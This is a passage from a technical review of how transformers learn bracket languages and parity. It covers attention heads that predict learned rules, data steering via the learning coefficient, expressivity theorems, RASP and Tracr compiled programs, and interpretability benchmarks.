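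Many other partial rules fit the training data as well, and some come close to Nested on the withheld strings. There are 167,960 possible withheld strings of length 20, which is close to the average length in the study. The following rules all require equal counts and differ in what else they check:

| Additional check | Share of withheld strings rejected |
|---|---|
| None (Equal-Count) | 0% |
| First bracket | 55% |
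| First and last brackets | 81% |
| First three and last three brackets | 93% |
| Every prefix (Nested) | 100% |

A network could therefore reject more than 90% of the withheld strings while ignoring the order of everything in the middle. Partial rules like this might explain why some networks have intermediate rejection rates, but showing that would require withheld strings whose only errors are far from both ends.

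### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could predict a network's rule without showing it any withheld strings. They looked at attention from the end marker, where the network gives its answer. A position is a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. They called a head hierarchical if its attention weights cleanly separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

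Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% rejected more than half of the withheld strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. No network had one in its first layer. This fits the construction, in which information about violations is available only after the first layer has computed the balance.

Li and colleagues tested the predictions on networks left out of the fitting by measuring how often a predictor ranked a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Random guessing would score 0.5.

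| Information used | Random networks left out | A whole combination of depth and weight decay left out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Familiar training settings predicted the rule better than attention did. Attention was useful when the settings were unfamiliar and predicted almost nothing themselves. But general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, worked as well as hierarchical heads, so the predictions don't depend on interpreting any head as a detector of nesting errors.

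### When the predictive heads get in the way

Hierarchical heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. About 81% of the networks with hierarchical heads had only the sign-matching type.

Li and colleagues then replaced all learned attention with uniform attention. Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer withheld strings than before, as expected if those heads help to implement Nested. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more, so these heads interfered with Nested even though their presence indicated it. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with weaker effects.

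The counting construction suggests a reason. Every withheld string ends with a balance of zero, so its last bracket is not a violation. A sign-matching head therefore shifts attention away from the violations. Uniform attention restores some weight to them, just as the construction's second layer averages errors from the whole string. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning Nested or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

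The heads that interfered were those that matched signs on the withheld strings, but about a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on withheld ones. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is the basis for the predictions, removing either type tended to lower the rejection rate. The heads used for the predictions were therefore more useful to the networks than the main result implies.

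A second experiment gives a clearer example of a pattern that predicts which rule a network follows but that the network doesn't seem to use. Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn English statements into questions, again with training data that fit two rules. Models with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb were more likely to follow the rule based on sentence structure, but removing such heads changed almost nothing.

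On familiar bracket strings, switching to uniform attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. This is expected from the constructions, since uniform attention is enough for counting. A researcher who ran the intervention only on familiar strings would therefore have concluded that the learned attention patterns hardly mattered.

### Choosing data to change the rule

Li and colleagues varied the network and kept the data fixed. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet instead changed the data to steer networks toward one rule, without adding any of the withheld strings.

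Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, a quantity from singular learning theory. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a solution. Halving the permitted increase in loss shrinks the volume of acceptable weights by a factor of about 2^λ, so a solution with a low λ leaves the weights more freedom. If Nested and Equal-Count fit n training examples equally well, then for large n

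log (P(Nested) / P(Equal-Count)) ≈ (λ_EQ − λ_N) log n

where P is the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to each solution given the data. Raising λ for one rule should therefore make the other more likely. The formula applies to ordinary training only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours, which Wang and Murfet treat as a hypothesis.

The coefficient λ depends on the data, so for each of 1,024 training strings they estimated how much giving the string extra weight would raise λ for each rule, a quantity called the string's susceptibility. Adding strings that raise λ_EQ more than λ_N should steer training toward Nested, and adding strings that do the reverse should steer it toward Equal-Count. From the 30 of Li and colleagues' two- and three-layer networks that they studied, they used the three with the highest rejection rates, about 91%,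 to represent Nested and the three with the lowest, between 0% and 11%, to represent Equal-Count.

Two kinds of invalid string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are balanced except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and they raised λ more for Nested. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one type and spend at least as many steps with a negative balance as with a positive one. They raised λ more for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind, put them in place of some of the original invalid ones, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

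| Training data | Example of an added string | Average rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| More almost nested strings | `(())))` | 0.4% |
| More almost equal strings | `))))((` | 49.7% |

Both rules still fit every training string, but the choice of strings changed which rule the networks learned. With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost equal strings had a weaker effect, which Wang and Murfet attribute to such strings already being common. In 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and about 500 are almost nested.

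Measurements of λ only partly supported the theory. As predicted, the almost nested strings raised λ for Nested and barely changed it for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet expected the almost equal strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both rules. It fell more for Nested, so the balance between the rules still moved in the intended direction. They suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the theory, which assumes very small ones. The second dataset replaced about two thirds of the original invalid strings.

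The counting construction may explain both results. The two example strings in the table have the same final balance divided by length, −1/3, so they should be equally easy for a network that only counts. But their average errors are 0.09 for `(())))` and 0.82 for `))))((`. Checking for ordering errors helps little with almost nested strings, which contain violations only at the last two positions, and helps more with almost equal strings, which contain many. That would explain why both datasets changed λ mainly for Nested.

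Wang and Murfet don't report a comparison with random changes of the same size. Both new datasets repeat some strings and contain fewer of the original invalid ones, and this loss of variety could itself affect which rule networks learn. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two datasets changed the rejection rate in opposite directions.

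## Why training can miss a solution that exists

All the networks trained by Li and colleagues found a rule that fit their data. On other tasks, training finds no exact solution, even though someone has written one down. Early work on this problem looked for limits in the architecture itself. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved one limit for hard attention and another for soft attention. (The journal version appeared in 2020.)

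### How much one symbol can matter

For hard attention, Hahn's proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that the first-layer heads attend to them. Each head then depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. After this is repeated for every layer, the output depends on at most c symbols, however long the string is.

For Dyck-1, Hahn sets the first fifth of the string to `(` and the last fifth to `)`. Fixing the brackets that attract the network's attention takes at most another tenth of the positions, so at least half remain free. The free brackets can make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the network's output depends on only c of them. In a long enough string, flipping one of the others can unbalance a balanced string without changing the output.

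The argument doesn't work for languages in which a few symbols can determine whether a string is valid. In Dyck-(1, 2), three opening brackets in a row make a string invalid, so setting the first fifth of the string to `(` would rule out every valid string. This is consistent with the later proof that hard attention can recognize every Dyck-(k, D).

With soft attention, one symbol's effect is at most a constant times 1/n because attention is spread over all n positions. If all scores lie between −A and A, no position gets more than e²ᴬ/n of the attention. Changing one symbol therefore changes the other positions' vectors only slightly, and later layers average these small changes again.

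This limits the network's confidence, not its accuracy. Suppose a long Dyck-2 prefix ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open. Changing the type of the open bracket changes which closing bracket is legal, but it barely changes the network's output. The network must therefore give the two types nearly equal probability, which adds about 1 bit to its loss whenever a closing bracket comes next. It could still predict the right type every time by giving it a probability of 50.1%. Hahn notes that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would have settled a major open problem in complexity theory.

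### An exact network for parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It is an extreme case for Hahn's theorem, because flipping any bit changes the answer. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) nevertheless built a soft-attention transformer that computes parity correctly at every length.

The network has two layers, two heads and nine components per position. A marker at position 0 comes before the string, and the network gives its answer there. Let n be the length including the marker and k the number of 1s. The network finds position k and checks whether that position is odd:

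1. Uniform attention computes k/n and 1/n.
2. At each position i, the feed-forward network computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), with every term divided by n. The result is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. The network subtracts the second head's output from the first's.

For the string 101, k is 2 and n is 4:

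| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | marker | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, k − i − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, k − i) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, k − i + 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of step 2, before division by n | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result marks position 2, which is even, so the head that favours even positions wins and the network rejects the string. When n is even, the final difference is

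s = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions, and the sign is positive if k is odd. With c = 1, the probability that the network assigns to "odd" is 47.6% for 101. At n = 1,000 it is about 50.00004% for an odd string and 49.99996% for an even one.

Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it was always right. But as the strings got longer, its loss approached 1 bit per string, the loss of random guessing. An extra layer that stores s next to −s and normalizes them without the small constant removes this problem. Hahn's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover such unlimited amplification. With the constant, the loss was lower than without normalization but still grew with length.

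An exact transformer for parity exists, but Chiang and Cholak report that transformers could not learn parity. They also found that transformers trained on a much easier language, the strings that start with a 1, failed on longer strings. If the first position's attention score exceeds the others by ln 100, about 4.6, that position gets 92% of the attention among 10 positions but only 9% among 1,000. With a lead of 2 ln n, where n is the number of positions, it gets 92% among 10 and 99.9% among 1,000. Multiplying the scores by log n makes the lead grow in this way, and in Chiang and Cholak's experiments it fixed the failure on longer strings.

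### Sharp minima

Parity's difficulty comes from depending on every bit. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits whose flipping would change the output, averaged over all inputs of a given length:

| Function | 3 bits | 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 3 | 101 |
| Are most bits 1? | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Is the first bit 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Are all bits 1? | 0.75 | Below 10⁻²⁸ |

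Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers can reach high sensitivity only at very sharp minima of the loss, where even a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to find the solution, even though it exists.

The parity network illustrates the problem, because one of its weights has to be more exact for longer strings. This weight is in the first layer, where it copies the average k/n, and its value is 1. If it were 1.02, a string with fifty 1s would mark position 51 instead of 50, and the answer would flip. At 1.01, the mark would fall halfway between the two positions, and the two heads would cancel each other out. With five hundred 1s, an error of 0.1% in this weight is enough to make them cancel.

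The theorem describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it. It also concerns very long inputs, networks without future masking and functions with a single output, so it doesn't directly cover the masked networks that predict brackets one at a time.

Average sensitivity can also be misleading for bracket recognition. Flipping any bracket in a balanced string unbalances it, so a balanced string of 20 brackets has a sensitivity of 20. But balanced strings are so rare that the average over all strings of that length is only 0.64. Training sets often contain about as many balanced strings as unbalanced ones, so the function's average sensitivity is much higher on the training data.

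### Normalization in trained bracket models

If shrinking attention outputs limit trained networks too, restoring their size should help on longer strings. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* tests this idea, starting with a task where a network must spread its probability evenly over all symbols absent from the input. Zsámboki and colleagues prove that if a one-layer network with uniform attention solves the task at lengths 1 and 2, it also solves it at longer lengths, given a condition on its outputs. However, the guaranteed margin between permitted and forbidden symbols shrinks in proportion to 1/length.

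They then trained two-layer networks with four heads on Dyck-(8, 10), using strings of up to 700 symbols and randomly chosen training settings. They measured the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol. On longer strings, networks that normalized after attention did better than those that normalized only the input to attention. On other bounded Dyck languages, networks that normalized both the input and the output of each step did best.

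We would expect this order from the uniform-attention solution by Wen and colleagues, which needs normalization directly on the attention output. The experiment suggests that normalization helps in practice, but it doesn't show whether the networks used uniform attention.

### What the loss rewards

Training minimizes a loss, and the loss may not favour the exact solution. The parity network without normalization gets every answer right, but at n = 1,000 its loss is only about a millionth of a bit lower than that of guessing. Raising the output weight to around a million would lower the loss further, but the network would again be extremely sensitive to small errors in its other parts.

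The depth-matching generator by Yao and colleagues has a milder form of this mismatch. After `[()`, it assigns each of the three legal symbols a probability of 28%, which passes its threshold of 25%. If the three symbols are equally likely to come next, the loss at this position is 1.84 bits, compared with 1.58 for a network that assigns each a third. Training from these weights would therefore move away from them, though here scaling up the output would lower the loss without changing the method.

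Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir made this kind of comparison in 2024 with a hand-built recurrent network. They found that the exact solution was not a minimum of the usual training objectives, even with penalties on large weights. It was a minimum when they used an objective that rewards short descriptions of the network and its data.

A loss averaged over positions can also hide errors that matter for the whole string. In a long Dyck-1 string, few positions have a depth of zero, so a network that never detects an empty stack has only a slightly higher average loss. This seems to have affected the largest recent comparison of theory and training.

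### Seven theories and one set of tasks

In October 2026, Awni Altabaa, Tobias Schnabel and Kiran Tomlinson compared seven theories of what transformers can do in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They derived a prediction of "easy" or "hard" from each theory for 19 tasks, including parity, majority, addition, retrieval, graph problems and four bracket languages. All the theories that apply to brackets predict that bounded depth is easy. They disagree about unlimited depth:

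| Theory | What it allows | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 | Right at training lengths | Right on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Masked hard attention | Hard | Hard | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or" and "not" | Hard | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, plus gates that compare a sum with a threshold | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
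| C-RASP | Programs that count symbols | Easy | Hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC | Many machines exchanging messages in a fixed number of rounds | Easy | Easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | A fixed amount of information from earlier to later symbols | Hard | Hard | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Functions whose output few bits can change | – | – | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

Altabaa and colleagues tested the predictions in two ways. In the first, they trained and tested networks on inputs of the same size, which ranged from 8 to 256. For brackets, size means the number of pairs, so the longest strings had 512 brackets. Every network had four layers, four heads, a width of 256 and rotary positional encoding, which represents the distance between positions by rotating queries and keys. The training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples, and they ran each setting with five random seeds. A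 task counted as easy if at least one network solved it at size 256.

The test of length generalization used training inputs of size 8 to 32 and test inputs of size up to 256. Each task had 135 networks, covering three network sizes and nine ways of handling position, with five seeds for each combination. A task counted as easy if at least one of its networks succeeded at every tested input size.

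On brackets, the networks had to predict the exact set of legal next symbols after every prefix. A string counted as correct only if every set was right, and a network needed 90% of strings correct to succeed. The results were:

| Language | Trained and tested at the same size | Trained on 8–32 pairs, tested on up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, depth at most 4 | Success at every size | Failure |
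| Dyck-2, depth at most 4 | Success at every size | Failure |
| Dyck-1, unlimited depth | Success up to 64 pairs | Success for 1 network of 135 |
| Dyck-2, unlimited depth | Success up to 64 pairs | Failure |

### Why the bounded and unbounded languages trade places

Dyck-1 with unlimited depth was hard at the training lengths but easy on longer strings. These results aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different networks. The network that generalized to longer strings had a start token but no positional encoding, and the test at the training lengths included no such network.

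The shorter training strings probably helped as well. Altabaa and colleagues drew strings uniformly from all balanced strings of a given size. With 256 pairs, such a string returns to depth zero only about twice before its end, so 0.4% of its inner positions give the network an example of an empty stack. With 8 to 32 pairs, the share is between 3% and 9%. The averages a counting network has to distinguish are also further apart in short strings.

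The failed networks' scores fit this explanation. On strings of 128 pairs or more, they got between 20% and 33% right. About a quarter of all balanced strings of that length never return to depth zero before the end. A network that ignored its input and always assumed a bracket was still open before the end would therefore be wrong at very few positions but still get only about 25% of strings right.

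When nesting depth is unlimited, a Dyck-1 network only has to detect whether the depth is zero, and an average of zero means the same thing at every length. With a limit of 4, it must also detect when the depth has reached 4. A network that counts by averaging then has to compare its average with about 4/i at position i, a threshold that shrinks as i grows. Random strings of 256 pairs reach the limit roughly 40 times, and one wrong set makes the whole string count as wrong. This could explain why networks that handled the limit at their training lengths failed on longer strings, although Altabaa and colleagues did not examine how their networks computed depth.

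In 2021, by contrast, Yao and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-(8, 10) that stayed almost perfect on longer strings. Two differences in setup may explain the better result. Those networks encoded position as a single increasing number, i/6000, which was not among the nine position encodings tested in 2026. Their test strings were also at most twice as long as the training strings, while the 2026 test strings were up to eight times as long.

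The 2021 measure was also more lenient, because it checked only whether the network chose the right type of closing bracket. A network that is right 99.9% of the time at each position looks almost perfect by that measure. If its errors were independent, it would predict all 513 sets in a string of 256 pairs correctly only about 60% of the time, below the 90% required in 2026. The results are compatible, but they don't show whether i/6000 would pass the stricter test.

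### Why "easy" predictions fail more often

Across the seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right at the training lengths, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones were. Part of this gap reflects the choice of tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out to be hard. The rest arises because an "easy" prediction often rests on a construction, which proves that a solution exists but not that training will find it. The support is even weaker for TC⁰, where the theorem shows only that transformers can't do more than these circuits, so they may be able to do less.

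A prediction that a language is hard can also be right for the wrong reason. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP all predict that parity is hard because none of them can express it, but Chiang and Cholak's network shows that soft attention can. In the experiments, networks still failed to fit even their training data. On 8-bit strings, with 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%, although a small lookup table could hold the answers for all 256 possible strings.

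Sensitivity explains this failure better, and it correctly predicts that networks can learn the parity of two or three fixed positions. But it wrongly predicts success when the input specifies which two or three positions to use. The function is still insensitive to most bits, but the network now has to combine retrieval with parity.

The clearest failure of learning came from a task without brackets, in which networks had to decide whether a particular edge appears in a list of a graph's edges. They failed when the only feedback was the final answer. When the question came before the list and the network received feedback after every edge, the same architecture solved the task at every size except 128. This shows that the network could represent a solution, although the extra feedback may not fully explain the improvement, since the position of the question also changed.

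### C-RASP and longer inputs

C-RASP was right most often in both tests. A C-RASP program can move information between positions only by counting. Its basic operation, #[j ≤ i : B(j)], gives the number of positions up to i where the statement B is true. A program for Dyck-1 can look like this:

```
opens(i)  = #[j ≤ i : symbol j is "("]
closes(i) = #[j ≤ i : symbol j is ")"]
bad(i)    = closes(i) > opens(i)
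errors(i) = #[j ≤ i : bad(j)]
accept if errors(n) = 0 and opens(n) = closes(n)
```

For `())(`, both bracket counts end at 2, but `bad` is true at position 3, so `errors` ends at 1 and the program rejects the string. The program uses the same two steps as the counting network built from uniform attention, but does not divide by position.

The program isn't written for any particular input length, so researchers hoped that C-RASP could predict length generalization. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* supports this idea with a theorem about an idealized learner that always picks the simplest transformer consistent with all inputs up to some length. If a suitable version of C-RASP can express the task, this learner eventually generalizes to longer inputs. Gradient descent may not pick the simplest transformer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a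 transformer trained in practice will generalize.

Counting is not enough for Dyck-2 with unlimited depth. After 100 opening brackets of two types, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible stacks, or about 10³⁰. A program with ten counts, each between 0 and 100, has at most 101¹⁰ combinations of counts, or about 10²⁰. Some stacks must therefore produce the same counts even though they need different closing brackets. With a depth limit, the program can keep a separate count for each combination of type and depth, much as the uniform-attention solution by Wen and colleagues keeps a separate direction for each.

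C-RASP correctly predicted that networks would generalize to longer inputs on majority and unlimited Dyck-1, and that they would fail to on parity and unlimited Dyck-2. It was wrong about three tasks. Two were the bounded bracket languages, for which C-RASP programs exist but no network generalized. The third was 1-hop induction, in which a network finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. No C-RASP program can do this for every input length, yet networks generalized in 5 of the 27 combinations of size and positional encoding.

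This last error occurs because attention can also look things up by content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a single softmax head can retrieve one of 2ᵐ stored items with a width of m + 2 (12 for 1,024 items), while a C-RASP program needs a size that grows at least as fast as 2ᵐ/m.

C-RASP correctly predicts that networks learn bounded Dyck languages at their training lengths, but the program behind that prediction only counts. The trained networks examined by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues looked up the last open bracket instead. So a theory can correctly predict that training will succeed while describing a different solution from the one training finds.

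### Output weights before attention

None of these theories describes the order in which a network learns its parts. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied this for a very simple language, the strings that contain a particular symbol s. The network doesn't know in advance which symbol s is. It has one layer with one head, and its output for a string w is

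f(w) = Σᵢ βᵢγᵢ(w) − 1

where γᵢ is the share of attention on all copies of symbol i, and βᵢ is that symbol's output weight. An attention score αᵢ for each symbol determines the shares. In the ideal solution, β is 2 for s and 0 for the other symbols, and s gets nearly all the attention whenever it is present. The output is then close to 1 for strings that contain s and exactly −1 for the rest.

Raising a symbol's attention score changes the output at the rate

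∂f/∂αᵢ = γᵢ (βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ)

If all the output weights are equal, the gradient for every symbol's attention score is zero, because moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the output. Training can't improve the attention scores until the output weights differ. It can improve the output weights while attention is still uniform, since strings with a larger share of s are more likely to belong to the language.

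Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that training only the attention or only the output weights fails for at least one choice of s. So does one attention step from uniform attention followed by training the output weights. An output step, an attention step and then further output training succeed for every s. The table gives the accuracy on test strings for this language and for "even pairs", the strings of a's and b's in which ab and ba together occur an even number of times:

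| Training order | Contains s | Even pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and output together | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| One output step, then one attention step | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training, which updates everything together, followed a similar order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the output weights separated first, the attention began to move at about step 31, and it was nearly saturated by step 127. But for strings that must contain both of two symbols, Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads, and training only the attention reached 94%, slightly more than the three-step order. They suggest that with several heads, some random output weights favour the right symbols from the start.

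That work didn't train networks on brackets, but the same formula suggests why counting may be easier to learn than looking up the last open bracket. Attention scores near zero give almost uniform attention, so an untrained network can already average over a prefix and only has to learn suitable values. A lookup needs attention that depends on depth, and its scores get no useful gradient until the first layer supplies the depth and the fetched bracket type affects the prediction. If this explanation is right, bracket networks should learn to count before they learn to look up the last open bracket. Sharma and colleagues found stable attention to that bracket by step 5,000, so testing this prediction would require examining earlier steps.

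## Compiling programs into weights and reading programs out of trained networks

A hand-built transformer and a trained one are easier to compare if researchers can write both as programs in the same language, rather than as lists of matrices. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section, is a later variant of RASP.

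### Select and aggregate

A RASP variable holds one value for each position. The built-in variables `tokens` and `indices` hold the input symbols and their positions. Arithmetic and logic work on each position separately, like the feed-forward step. Only two basic operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions. `select` marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and `aggregate` gives each position the average of a variable over the positions marked for it. Together they act like one head with average hard attention.

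This is a shortened form of the Dyck-1 program by Weiss and colleagues:

```
prefix  = select(indices, indices, <=)
balance = aggregate(prefix, 1 if tokens == "(" else -1)
errors  = aggregate(prefix, 1 if balance < 0 else 0)
label   = "F" if errors > 0 else ("T" if balance == 0 else "P")
```

This four-line program implements the counting recognizer with its two averages. It labels every prefix: T if it is balanced, P if adding more brackets could balance it, and F if no added brackets could. For `())(`, the labels are P, T, F and F. Each `aggregate` becomes an attention head in a later layer than the values it averages. Since `errors` depends on `balance`, the program needs two layers with one head each.

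With several types of bracket, each closing bracket must also find its partner. `select` can test a condition, but it can't choose the most recent of several marked positions. Weiss and colleagues solve this by numbering the brackets at each depth, where the depth of a closing bracket is the depth just before it:

| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
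| Number at that depth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The partner of a closing bracket is the opening bracket at the same depth whose number is one lower. (The paper's example has the same nesting but misprints the last number as 3.) The program takes four layers with at most two heads each, for any number of bracket types. If the language also had an operation for picking the best of the marked positions, the program could look up the most recent opening bracket at the right depth, as the recognizer by Yao and colleagues does. It would then need only three layers with one head.

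The program has no depth limit, but it uses exact numbers and allows any function at a single position. It therefore avoids the margin and precision problems that take up much of the work in a real construction. It also doesn't specify how wide the network must be.

### Testing the predicted sizes

A RASP program gives an upper bound on the number of layers and heads that a task needs. To test whether transformers of that size can learn the task, Weiss and colleagues trained four per task on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 symbols. They then trained smaller ones the same way. The table shows average accuracy in percent. A double histogram gives the number of distinct symbols that occur as often as each symbol in the sequence.

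| Task | Predicted layers and heads | Predicted size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Sorting | 2 layers, 1 head | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Double histogram | 2 layers, 2 heads | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Dyck-2 | 3 layers, 1 head | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 |
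| Sorting by frequency | 3 layers, 2 heads | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

The predicted sizes were nearly always enough. They were clearly necessary for reversing but not for sorting, where the networks learned a different algorithm. The sorting program handles any alphabet, but the test used a fixed one, which lets a single layer with roughly uniform attention count how often each symbol occurs and work out the sorted order from the counts.

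The bracket results are harder to interpret. Removing a layer lowers accuracy only slightly, but accuracy here is the share of correct labels, and most labels are easy. A one-layer network can label a prefix from its current balance. That label is wrong only if the balance went negative earlier and has since recovered, as at the end of `())(`.

The sizes are also little evidence of which algorithm a trained network uses. On both bracket tasks, the trained networks' attention didn't match the attention in the programs, though it did when the task was to count how often each symbol occurs in an input with a start marker. For three other tasks, but not for the bracket tasks, Weiss and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. The networks then learned similar patterns and scored at least 99%, so training could reach these solutions when the attention was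 supervised directly.

### Turning a program into weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out where each operation belongs in a transformer, but they didn't produce the weights. Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, does this in six steps:

1. It draws a graph showing which variables depend on which.
2. It works out every value that each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
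3. It turns each operation into a block of weights. An operation on single positions becomes a feed-forward block, which works as a lookup table for categories and as a series of straight lines for numbers. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own components in the vector at each position.
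6. It combines the blocks into the matrices of a standard transformer without layer normalization.

Tracr accepts only part of RASP. For example, it can't compile a program that joins two `select` conditions with "and". The numbering program for several bracket types does this repeatedly, so a programmer would have to rewrite it first.

The compiled networks are also larger than necessary. A hand-built network needs two components per position for the letter-counting task from the first section, while Tracr's version has 14. Twelve of those hold the input, including its position, a start marker and a constant. Tracr's version also has an empty attention step at the beginning and an empty feed-forward step at the end, because the program starts with an operation on single positions and the architecture always starts with attention. On more complicated programs, the rule for assigning blocks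 to layers can produce more layers than needed.

### Known answers for interpretability tools

Researchers test interpretability tools on compiled models because they already know the correct explanation of how those models work. Tiwari and colleagues checked their depth probes this way, and in 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues used compiled models to evaluate a method that automatically searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists two public collections of programs for such tests, one with 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers.

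Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum requirement, because trained networks are messier. They compressed their models by training a matrix that maps all the variables into fewer dimensions, while keeping the other weights fixed. The letter-counting network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. The training removed information about irrelevant letters and mostly kept the variables that matter in separate dimensions.

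The same procedure changed how a sorting network works. The compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. This happened even though Lindner and colleagues had penalized differences between the two networks' layer outputs. The compiled network stores each symbol's target position as a one-hot vector, while the compressed one seems to use a single number. So a small amount of training made the original program an inexact description of the network.

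InterpBench, published by Rohan Gupta and colleagues in 2024, addresses this problem by training networks to follow a known program internally as well as to give the right answers. During training, the researchers swap parts of the computation between inputs and train the network to change its output as the program predicts. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, and the program still describes the computation. But the networks follow that program because they were trained to, so they can't show which algorithms would emerge without that requirement.

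### Programs that training misses

Researchers can also use compilers to study failures of training. ALTA, a language and compiler that Peter Shaw and colleagues published in 2025, supports loops by applying the same layer repeatedly. They wrote ALTA programs for parity and addition that work on inputs of any length, and examined why training on examples does not produce the same behaviour. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues name ALTA as the closest earlier work to their own comparison of written and trained networks.

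One ALTA experiment gave the network more feedback by training it on the program's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. Weiss and colleagues' attention penalty is similar. Both methods, like the step-by-step feedback in Altabaa and colleagues' graph task, help show whether a network fails because of its architecture or because training didn't find a solution.

### Training networks that print as code

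Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen took a different approach in 2023 with what they called Transformer Programs. They restricted the architecture so that every trained network corresponds to a program in Python. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, describe the restrictions:

- Each variable has its own place in the vector and holds either a category or a number.
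- An attention head uses a learned matching rule either to copy a category from one position or to add up numbers from all matching positions.
- A feed-forward block is a lookup table that takes a few variables and returns a category.
- A final classifier adds up a score for each possible answer and chooses the highest.

Gradient descent can't make small adjustments to a discrete choice, such as which variable a head reads, so during training each head reads a weighted mixture of variables. A setting called the temperature gradually falls from 3 to 0.01, which concentrates the weight on one variable. After training, each head reads only that variable, and software prints the network as code.

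Lee and colleagues audited these networks on nine tasks. They trained 2,160 of them, with one to four layers and five random seeds for each of 48 configurations. The bracket tasks used strings of 15 brackets and the same three labels as the RASP programs. Lee and colleagues counted a string as correct only if every label was right:

| Task | Correct labels, best network | Correct strings, best network | Correct strings, five six-layer networks |
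|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% | 90.15–97.55% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35% | 95.75% | 81.90–96.50% |

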